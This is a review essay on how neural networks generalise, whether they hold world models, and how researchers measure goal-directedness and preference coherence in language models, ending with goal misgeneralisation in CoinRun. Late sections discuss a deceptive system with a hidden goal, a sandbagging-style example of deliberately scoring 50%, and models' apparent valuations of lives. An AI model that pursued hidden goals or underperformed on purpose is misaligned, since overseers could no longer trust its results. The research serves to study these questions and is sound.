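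One study examined kernel machines, which learn how much weight to give to a fixed set of features and can't develop new circuits. They learn simple parts of a function before complicated ones. With little data, they predict from the average of the training tasks. Next they learn to multiply each earlier output by its input and add up the results. With a single weight w, each output is w times its input plus noise, so the average of output × input is about w times the average squared input. This gives an estimate of w even if w never appeared in training. The machines need far more data to learn the complicated terms that pull this estimate toward the nearest training task.

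On this account, a network generalises because it has not yet finished fitting the training data, and it can later memorise because the distribution of its training tasks differs from a perfect bell curve. Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers with three sets of 256 tasks. The sets had the same average and the same spread in every direction but differed in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. The transformer trained on the ordinary set generalised and then memorised. Reducing the kurtosis to 30% of its usual value delayed memorisation, and with no kurtosis the transformer kept generalising throughout training.

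The number of tasks was the same in each case, so it can't explain the difference. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues might explain it if memorising gives a smaller loss advantage when the tasks look more like a bell curve. Fitting the formula to these runs would show whether the advantage shrinks by the right amount.

In a different task, the two solutions do use different mechanisms. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which the probability of each next symbol depends on the current one. Each sequence followed one of a fixed number of probability tables. To generalise, the network finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came after them. To memorise, it combines all the neighbouring pairs of symbols into one vector that identifies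 the table, and a later layer uses this vector to predict the next symbol. When the researchers copied the vector from a sequence that followed table B into one that followed table A, the network's predictions followed table B.

Which mechanism developed depended partly on how quickly the network could learn each one. With 94 tables, runs that differed only in their random starting point either formed the generalising circuit early or had not formed it after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain that whichever circuit predicts better at first also receives more of the learning signal, which increases its lead. When they slowed the learning of the generalising circuit without changing what the network could compute, the number of tables needed for generalisation roughly doubled. The finished solutions were as accurate and as complex as before, so loss and complexity alone cannot explain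 the change.

Gibson and colleagues also estimate that above about 7,000 tables their network would never switch to memorising, probably because it can't store that many. They extrapolated this figure from the time that networks with fewer tables took to switch. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the same order of events in a mathematical model of documents about different topics. In that model, a period of general in-context learning gives way to a specialised solution, and the period lasts longer as the number of topics grows.

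### Good orbits, bad forces

In the urn game, researchers know both candidate solutions in advance and can compare a network's outputs with each. For a richer domain they may know only one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, wanted to know whether a network that predicts the paths of planets has learned Newton's mechanics. Johannes Kepler could already predict these paths in the seventeenth century from the rule that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other problems:

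force = G × (mass of sun × mass of planet) / distance²

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions in new systems had an R-squared above 0.9999. They then gave the network a little new data and examined how it generalised. They call this test an inductive bias probe, though unlike a probe in the usual sense, it doesn't read the network's activations.

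The lift in the five-storey building shows how this works, since one of their test problems is almost the same, with an added move for staying put:

1. Choose the world model to test. Here, the state is the floor.
2. Give every floor a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 histories of moves according to the floor on which they end.
3. Train a copy of the network on these examples.
4. Have the copy label new histories.
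5. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, using a fresh copy each time.
6. Compare the labels that the copies gave to pairs of histories.

The histories "up" and "up, up, down" both end on floor 2, so a network that generalises by floor should always give them the same label. "Up" and "up, up" end on different floors, so their labels should differ about half the time. The first comparison measures whether the network treats histories that end in the same state alike, and the second measures whether it distinguishes between states. Vafa and colleagues scale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

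A transformer whose predicted moves were always legal scored 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An older design, the LSTM, did better, scoring 0.78 and 0.92. The networks were more likely to confuse two positions if the same moves were legal in both, as they are on floors 2, 3 and 4. This is understandable, because they were trained only to predict the next move.

In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the inductive bias probe. A transformer that had never seen a game scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning to play had not helped. But when the researchers trained both networks to judge which colour had more discs on the board, the one that had already learned Othello was right 96% of the time and the other 75%, so learning the game had clearly given the first network useful information about the board. A poor score on the probe is therefore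 weak evidence that a network has no usable representation of the state.

Planets have continuous states, so two inputs almost never have exactly the same state. For the planet data, Vafa and colleagues created outputs that were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. They compared the network with an oracle, a simple learner that receives these quantities directly. When the oracle made similar predictions for two inputs, the network often did not.

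They also trained the network to predict forces. After seeing the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of predictions. From the network's predictions, the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and three left out the distance from the sun. The program found the correct law every time when it was given the oracle's predictions.

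Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, out of heuristics that don't generalise. The network clearly failed to learn Newton's law, but the five formulas are weaker evidence that it uses five laws. All five samples came from the predictions of one trained network, so the same function produced them all. If that function is too irregular for any short formula to fit, the program may return a different bad approximation each time.

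### Kepler's model and Newton's

Even perfect orbit predictions would have been poor evidence that the network had learned Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit in the training data was an exact ellipse. A network that knew only Kepler's ellipses could have predicted them all.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the format of the network's data was another obstacle. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. It had to learn the order of the tokens from the orbits, and it did so only partly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read positions from the trained network's token representations, R-squared was 0.86, and a circular orbit came out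 as four fuzzy clusters. Because the force depends on distance, a network that can't locate the planet precisely will have trouble calculating it.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the networks learned to tolerate errors in their own predictions. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens.

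They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Newton's mechanics needs only two. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units that make its acceleration 1, and the time step is 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it toward the sun by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

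| Positions the network can see | R-squared for forces | R-squared for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Linear probes could read the gravitational force almost perfectly from the network that received two past positions. From the network that received 100, they could instead read the length, width and orientation of the ellipse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network learned a Newtonian model and the second a Keplerian one, which fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it.

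If this interpretation is right, the Keplerian network has a coherent world model rather than a bag of heuristics. A few numbers describe the whole orbit, and one rule covers every orbit in the data. Vafa and colleagues tested for a different model, Newton's mechanics, so failing their test doesn't show that a network has no general model of orbits. The new result also doesn't show that the original network was Keplerian, since that network had different inputs and a poor map of space.

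The evidence for the two models comes from linear probes, and no interventions show that the networks use what the probes read. The two models also differ less than their names suggest. In these simulations the sun never changes, so a planet's position and velocity determine both the force on it and its ellipse. R-squared values of about 0.9 confirm that each network had nearly all the information for the other description. The networks differed in which quantities a linear probe could read precisely.

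The two models would still make different mistakes. If a spacecraft fired its engine briefly and moved to a new orbit, the network with two positions should be correct again two steps after the engine stopped. The network with 100 positions would still be fitting its ellipse to many points from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues expect Newtonian models to handle unfamiliar situations better, but they didn't test this. On ordinary orbits the networks with longer histories made smaller errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so a developer who chose by accuracy on familiar data would have kept the Keplerian model.

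## When a system has a goal, and how coherently it pursues it

A network that predicts orbits may have an excellent model of the solar system, but it does nothing to move a planet to any particular place. Having a world model is different from having a goal, and people often confuse both with having consistent preferences.

### World models, preferences and goals

OthelloGPT has a world model without a goal. The version trained on random games tracks the board very well, but it learned only to predict legal moves. In a random game, a move that loses the lead is as likely as one that wins, so a good predictor gives both the same probability.

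Preferences are coherent if they could all come from one ranking. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa should also prefer tea to cocoa. If they prefer cocoa to tea, their preferences form a cycle. A café could charge this customer a few cents to swap a cocoa for coffee, a few more to swap the coffee for tea, and a few more to swap the tea for cocoa. The customer would end up with the original drink and less money.

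A system can have coherent preferences without a goal. Suppose a program compares sentences of different lengths, two at a time, and always picks the longer one. Its preferences will never form a cycle, because length puts all the sentences in one order. But the program has no model of what the sentences describe and does nothing to bring it about.

A system is goal-directed to the degree that we can explain its behaviour as using its abilities to reach a particular outcome. For example, a toy car might have a light sensor on each side and steer toward the brighter side. On a clear floor, it will reach a lamp from any starting point and correct its course if someone turns it around, though it has no map of the room. Its maker could also wire it to choose red lamps over blue, blue over green and green over red. It would still reach the chosen lamp every time, even though its choices formed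 a cycle.

An agent that maximises expected utility has all three properties. It takes probabilities from its world model and utilities from its preferences, then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This may be why people readily infer one property from another.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may treat a system as having beliefs and goals whenever this helps us predict it. He called this the intentional stance. We could in principle predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its circuits, or from its code, but it is much easier to assume that it is trying to win and will play a good move. We can assume this without finding anything like a desire inside the program.

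MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a number. They calculate how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs toward it 80% of the time. They predict its choices with a formula that allows for any level of skill:

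probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

When β is zero, the formula predicts random choices, and as β grows, it predicts the better action more and more often. The value that fits this mouse best gives an 80% chance of running toward the cheese. The score is the average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this prediction, minus the same figure for random choices:

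(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always ran toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. So would a mouse that always ran away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility of cheese.

Critics of rational explanations complain that an analyst can always find a goal that fits the behaviour. A mouse that always turns left, for example, perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards turning left. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the goal over outcomes in the world instead of the system's own actions. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be uninformative. Researchers still have to choose which outcomes to consider and may overlook the one that matters, so a low score doesn't establish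 that a system has no goal.

We also can't tell from the score whether the mouse is seeking cheese or running toward a lamp that always hangs above the cheese. Both kinds of mouse behave the same way until someone moves the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements apply only to the circumstances in which they were made, and suggest that studying a network's internals might eventually work better.

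### Does a model use the abilities it has?

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may be making little effort, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by comparing a system with the best it could do given its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the same abilities − random result)

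If the mouse's nose is right 80% of the time and the mouse always follows it, the mouse's score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. The same mouse would score 0.19 out of 0.69 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if the researchers recorded where the cheese was but not what the mouse smelled.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models on building towers from blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%. The researchers tested each ability separately, such as estimating one block's height. They then simulated how well the model would do on a larger task if it performed each part as well as it had when tested on that part alone.

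Suppose a model must stack the two tallest of four blocks. Towers average 15 cm with random choices and 17 cm with perfect ones. If the model measures blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm but its towers average 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67. Limited skill explains 0.2 cm of its 0.8 cm shortfall, and unused skill explains the other 0.6 cm.

Every model took fewer measurements per block in the larger tasks than when it only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Two GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait, but every task involved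 blocks. The models date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies.

Taking fewer measurements could be resource-rational. To build the tallest tower, a model needs to know which blocks are tallest but not their exact heights. But measuring less led most of the models to choose worse blocks. Whether the saved effort was worth it depends on how much their training had penalised long answers, which nobody measured. Everitt and colleagues point out that their score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, and that developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly. A model that pursued this other goal well could get a low score.

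### A language model in a grid world

Neither measure requires researchers to look inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and a goal square, and asked it to move one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The researchers checked whether each move lay on a shortest route to the goal.

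The model made more mistakes in larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. This is evidence against the model following crude rules such as "when in doubt, go right".

The researchers then added a key and a locked door to a small maze. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the others went toward the key. The researchers don't report what share of non-optimal moves would go toward the key by chance, which could easily be half.

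There is clearer evidence of a bias in another grid, which had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, whereas a model with no preference between the routes would do so in at most about half. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key triggered a shortcut that usually works in stories about games.

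They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A small neural network used as a probe correctly identified the contents of about 75% of squares before the model began its written reasoning and 60% afterward. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was 39% accurate, compared with 76% for the non-linear one. The recovered maps were blurred. Even in the largest grids, the most likely positions of the model and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones, but many walls were missing.

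Probe accuracy for the next move instead rose from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, probes did better before reasoning, though they predicted all five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that, with reasoning, the model's activations encode less about the layout of the grid and more about the immediate choice.

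To test whether the model acts on its internal map, they worked out the best moves on the map they had decoded. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. They take this to mean that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. The decoded map became the better predictor when they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, though this also made more moves count as correct.

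Interventions gave little evidence that the model uses the map the probes found. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had found it did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched all the layers at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the answer. The model may not use the map, because it can attend to the text of the grid at any point.

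A rough map combined with a simple heuristic would fit most of these results. The model may keep track of roughly where it and the goal are, head toward the goal, and use written reasoning to get around walls. Heading toward the goal works equally well after a rotation, and it needs only the information that the probes recovered best. This heuristic always works on an open floor but is often wrong in a maze, which is consistent with the model's accuracy falling from 100% on open floors to 67% in the densest mazes. The attraction to keys would be a separate learned association.

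A model that planned with a full map, but made more mistakes in longer searches, would produce much the same pattern. Researchers could look for a difference in the mistakes. If a model relies on the heuristic instead, its wrong moves in mazes should usually reduce the straight-line distance to the goal.

### Preferences that become more coherent with scale

The researchers chose the grid's goal, but language models might have preferences that nobody gave them on purpose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and required an answer of "A" or "B".

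They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assigns each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If two average utilities differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time. The more accurately such a formula predicts the model's choices, the more they look like choices from a single ranking.

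The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if each choice were a coin flip. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the activations, more accurately in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models.

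Some of the apparent values were alarming. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each:

utility = a × ln N + b

From these curves, they calculated that GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such figures are sensitive to small changes in the curves. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp(Δb / a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. With a slope of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of 10 to 1, but a difference of 0.7 gives only 4 to 1.

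Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found shifts of about this size when they placed the question within different tasks. They asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of the outcomes stayed broadly the same, but exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reworded the question, translated it and put unrelated text before it, but had not changed the task. An exchange rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to a model's behaviour in another.

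*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that a model's scores for different countries become more uniform when it can give a neutral answer instead of being forced to choose. A slight but consistent leaning is enough to produce a coherent ranking under forced choice, so this finding doesn't show that the ranking was random. But the ranking doesn't show whether the model would still express that leaning if it could answer neutrally.

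Other researchers infer preferences from what models do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices between uncertain actions describe models' later actions substantially better than stated preferences do. But revealed preferences may be less orderly, since *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study that found them only moderately coherent.

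### Preferences that do not motivate

If a model's preferences work as goals, it should try harder when success would bring about an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first fitted utilities to some of each model's choices, and these predicted 94.4% of the rest on average. Then they asked the model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told it that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking.

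Other language models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the entries could have done better, because entries won 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt added an explicit appeal for effort. The promised outcome could also affect their work, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written when the prompt promised nothing.

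This is the best available example of coherent preferences without goal-directedness, but the models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, and a person who did so might not try harder either. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused. A model's ranking may therefore influence what it recommends without affecting how hard it works.

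### How much of the error is random?

Another way to look for a goal is to repeat a task and see whether the system fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided error into bias and variance, as statisticians do to explain why simple rules can predict well. But instead of training a model many times, they gave one trained model the same task many times, usually at least 30, so variance here is the scatter among that model's own answers. They define

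error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The cash registers give a small example. Suppose three faulty machines charge the wrong price for a $4 loaf:

| Charge for the loaf | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| $4 or $6, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| $2 or $6, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula designed for probabilities.

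Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence even though they were about as accurate. A larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models.

The results for model size were mixed. With larger Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger of these transformers ended closer to that point, but their bias had fallen faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was random.

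Averaging several answers reduced the variance and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. For the register that charges $4 or $6, averaging four charges would cut the variance from 1 to 0.25 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post, they gave the example of an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They added that developers should worry relatively more about training a system toward a badly chosen goal, which would produce consistent errors.

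### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The paper originally called its measure "incoherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objected that this name encouraged readers to confuse the ratio with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A nearly perfect system can have a ratio close to 1 if its few errors are random, and a broken one that always gives the same wrong answer has a ratio of 0. RobertM also argued that the small transformers' bias showed a lack of ability rather than a different goal, and that the paper emphasised the settings in which larger models did worse. In Google's Gemma 3 family, by contrast, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions.

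Two of the paper's authors replied in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One agreed that the term had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The other apologised for the hastily written blog post, which they had since revised, but defended the paper. This author argued that measuring how error divides into bias and variance is informative because companies work hard to reduce total error but not to change that division. The author also said that two of the three comparisons of intelligence showed a clear rise in error-incoherence. But those two are the experiment with small transformers and a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models. The third, which tested language models, gave mixed results.

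The finding about reasoning length has held up better, though its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that a short argument can support only a few of a question's possible answers, while longer arguments can make more of them seem plausible. If so, the questions themselves would make longer attempts produce more varied answers, whichever model was used. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes.

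One commenter thought the finding trivial. The commenter counted mistakes as variance and argued that harder tasks lead to more of them, but give no reason to expect a model to pursue a wrong goal more consistently, so the random share of the error should rise. However, a mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias. If a program fails a certain test with probability p, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p × (1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. Failing more often therefore lowers error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues scored the programming tasks this way, test by test, and error-incoherence still rose with the number of actions.

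### A fixed goal with scattered results

Even if most of a system's errors are random, it may still have a stable goal. For example, an archer might always aim one metre to the right of the target. If the arrows scatter around that point with a variance of 4, the error-incoherence is 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8. If practice reduces the variance to 0.25, the error-incoherence falls to 0.2. The archer's aim is the same throughout, and averaging many arrows would have revealed it from the beginning.

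GPT-OSS-20B picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.83. By this measure the error is mostly random, but the model's choice between two equally short routes shows a systematic bias toward keys. To find such a bias, researchers need to look at the direction of the errors as well as their spread.

The author who defended the paper argued that a deceptive system with a hidden goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that its developers did not want. Whether it would depends on which outcome the researchers measure. Suppose a student wants to score exactly 50% on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and picks the questions to get wrong, and the wrong answers, at random. If the student repeats the exam many times and we score each option as 0 or 1, the squared bias per question is 0.33 and the variance is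 0.67, so two thirds of the error looks random. But the total score is 50% every time. As with MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a researcher who chose the wrong variable could miss the goal completely.

Random behaviour can also be the best way to pursue a goal. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who follows any pattern gives an observant opponent an advantage, so it is safest to choose each move at random. Another commenter raised this objection and noted that a writer who uses a language model for ideas may want it to vary its answers.

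A third commenter defended a weaker form of the inference. If a highly capable system had the wrong goal, it would usually know the best way to reach it, and so would fail in the same way each time. Random failures are therefore some evidence against such a system. Suppose the probability that a model has a stable wrong goal is initially 50%, and that mostly random failures have a 50% chance if it has such a goal and a 90% chance if it does not. Observing them would lower the probability of a stable wrong goal to 36%.

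On many of the tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI*, even this small change may be too large. Misunderstanding a chemistry question usually wouldn't help a model achieve a wrong goal, so a model with such a goal would make the same random mistakes as a model without one. The two chances would then be equal, so the probability would stay at 50%. To learn about a model's goals, researchers need tasks on which a model with a different goal would act differently.

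## Predicting goal-directed behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Developers can test a model only in situations they have thought of, but people will use it in others. One argument about how to predict its behaviour there has four premises:

1. An agent that does well at many long tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment.
2. If an agent has such a model and a goal, we can predict its behaviour in a new situation by asking what would serve the goal.
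3. If it has heuristics instead, we need to know which cues they respond to and what happens when the cues conflict.
4. By looking inside the agent, we can find out which description fits.

### Does competence require a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the first premise. The agent in the proof can see the complete state of its environment, and the number of possible states is finite. The probability that an action leads from one state to another is fixed, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as fetching a tool and then repairing a machine, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

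The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If this holds for every goal up to depth n, an observer can work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. For an outcome with true probability P, the observer's error is at most

√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

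The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot has learned to use a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. Researchers tell it to press a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times. Red wins if the door opens more than six times, and blue wins otherwise. Red has a 65% chance of winning, so a competent robot presses red. If red needs more than seven openings, its chance falls to 38% and the robot presses blue. The researchers can infer from this change of button that the door opens about 70% of the time.

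With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. The error is also at most 0.07 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals of depth 1,001. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 1%, the limit on the error at depth 101 is 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the outcome is possible.

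The theorem does not cover agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at goals it must reach immediately after its first action without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method's average error was still low and shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses agents that see only part of the state.

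The theorem shows that the agent's policy, the rule that selects an action given a situation and a goal, contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent stores these probabilities or uses them to plan. The theorem would apply to an enormous table listing the best action for every history and goal, or to a large enough bag of heuristics. The result therefore limits how badly a bag of heuristics can represent the world if it performs well, but we can't use it to determine whether an agent has a bag of heuristics.

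The theorem also applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals on request, so it does not cover a network trained to win one game. It concerns new goals in a familiar environment, whereas an unfamiliar situation often means an old goal in a changed environment. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with such changes takes strictly more knowledge. For example, an agent may know that two things always occur together without knowing which causes the other, and this does no harm until someone interferes with one of them.

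### Two models that fit the same patients

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how much an observer could predict from an agent's past behaviour if the agent has a world model and the observer knows its goal. They assumed that the agent always takes the action it expects to work best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the familiar environment.

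In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B and tries to help as many patients as possible. Blood pressure also affects the results. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works for patients with good and poor blood pressure. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure.

Two models of the illness agree on all the past data but disagree about the second drug. The table shows the patients each treatment helps, as a percentage of all patients:

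| Group | Helped by A | Helped by B |
|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure already (40% of patients) | 20% | 40% |
| Poor blood pressure, no second drug (60%) | 20% | 20% |
| The same 60% on the second drug, first model | 0% | 40% |
| The same 60% on the second drug, second model | 60% | 0% |

Without the second drug, B helps 60% of patients and A helps 40%, so the AI chooses B whichever model it has. With the second drug, the first model predicts that B will help 80% and A 20%, so an AI with that model should still choose B. The second model predicts that A will help 80% and B 40%, so an AI with that model should switch to A. We could not predict which the AI will choose from its earlier choices, however many we had observed.

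Bellot and colleagues derived limits on what the AI could believe. Among patients whose blood pressure was already good, B helps 20 percentage points more of all patients than A does. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what happens when their blood pressure improves, and in the extreme cases B helps all of them and A none, or the reverse. Since neither treatment affects blood pressure here, the possible advantage of B is

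0.2 ± 0.6, or from −0.4 to 0.8

The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so we can't rule out either choice. If 90% of patients had already had good blood pressure and B's lead among them had been the same, the range would be 0.2 ± 0.1. The AI would then choose B under any model that fits the data. Prediction from behaviour can therefore work when situations like the new one are common enough in the old data, but it may fail when the situation is unlike those in the data.

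A competent AI may be wrong about the second drug while being right about everything it has seen, because it learned from the same patients. So we can't avoid the problem by finding out what the drug really does and assuming that the AI knows this too. We need to add to the second premise that predicting what an agent will do requires knowing both its goal and what its model implies about the new situation.

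### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known failure of this kind of prediction comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning to cross a level full of obstacles and enemies and collect a coin. During training, the agent started on the left and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

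The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for the coin, but the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

It is less clear that the agent had a goal at all. Rohin Shah and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), describe its goal as reaching the end of the level. Other researchers say it learned to run to the right. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour on levels that always run from left to right, even if the coin is moved. A level with its end on the left would help distinguish them, because an agent with the goal of reaching the end would go left if it could recognise the end, while one that had learned to run right would still go right.

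Slightly more varied training changed the result. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), another agent learned the intended goal after seeing levels with the coin in new places, even without rewards there. Both results suggest that the agent could easily have learned to seek the coin, but that the original levels did not require it to.

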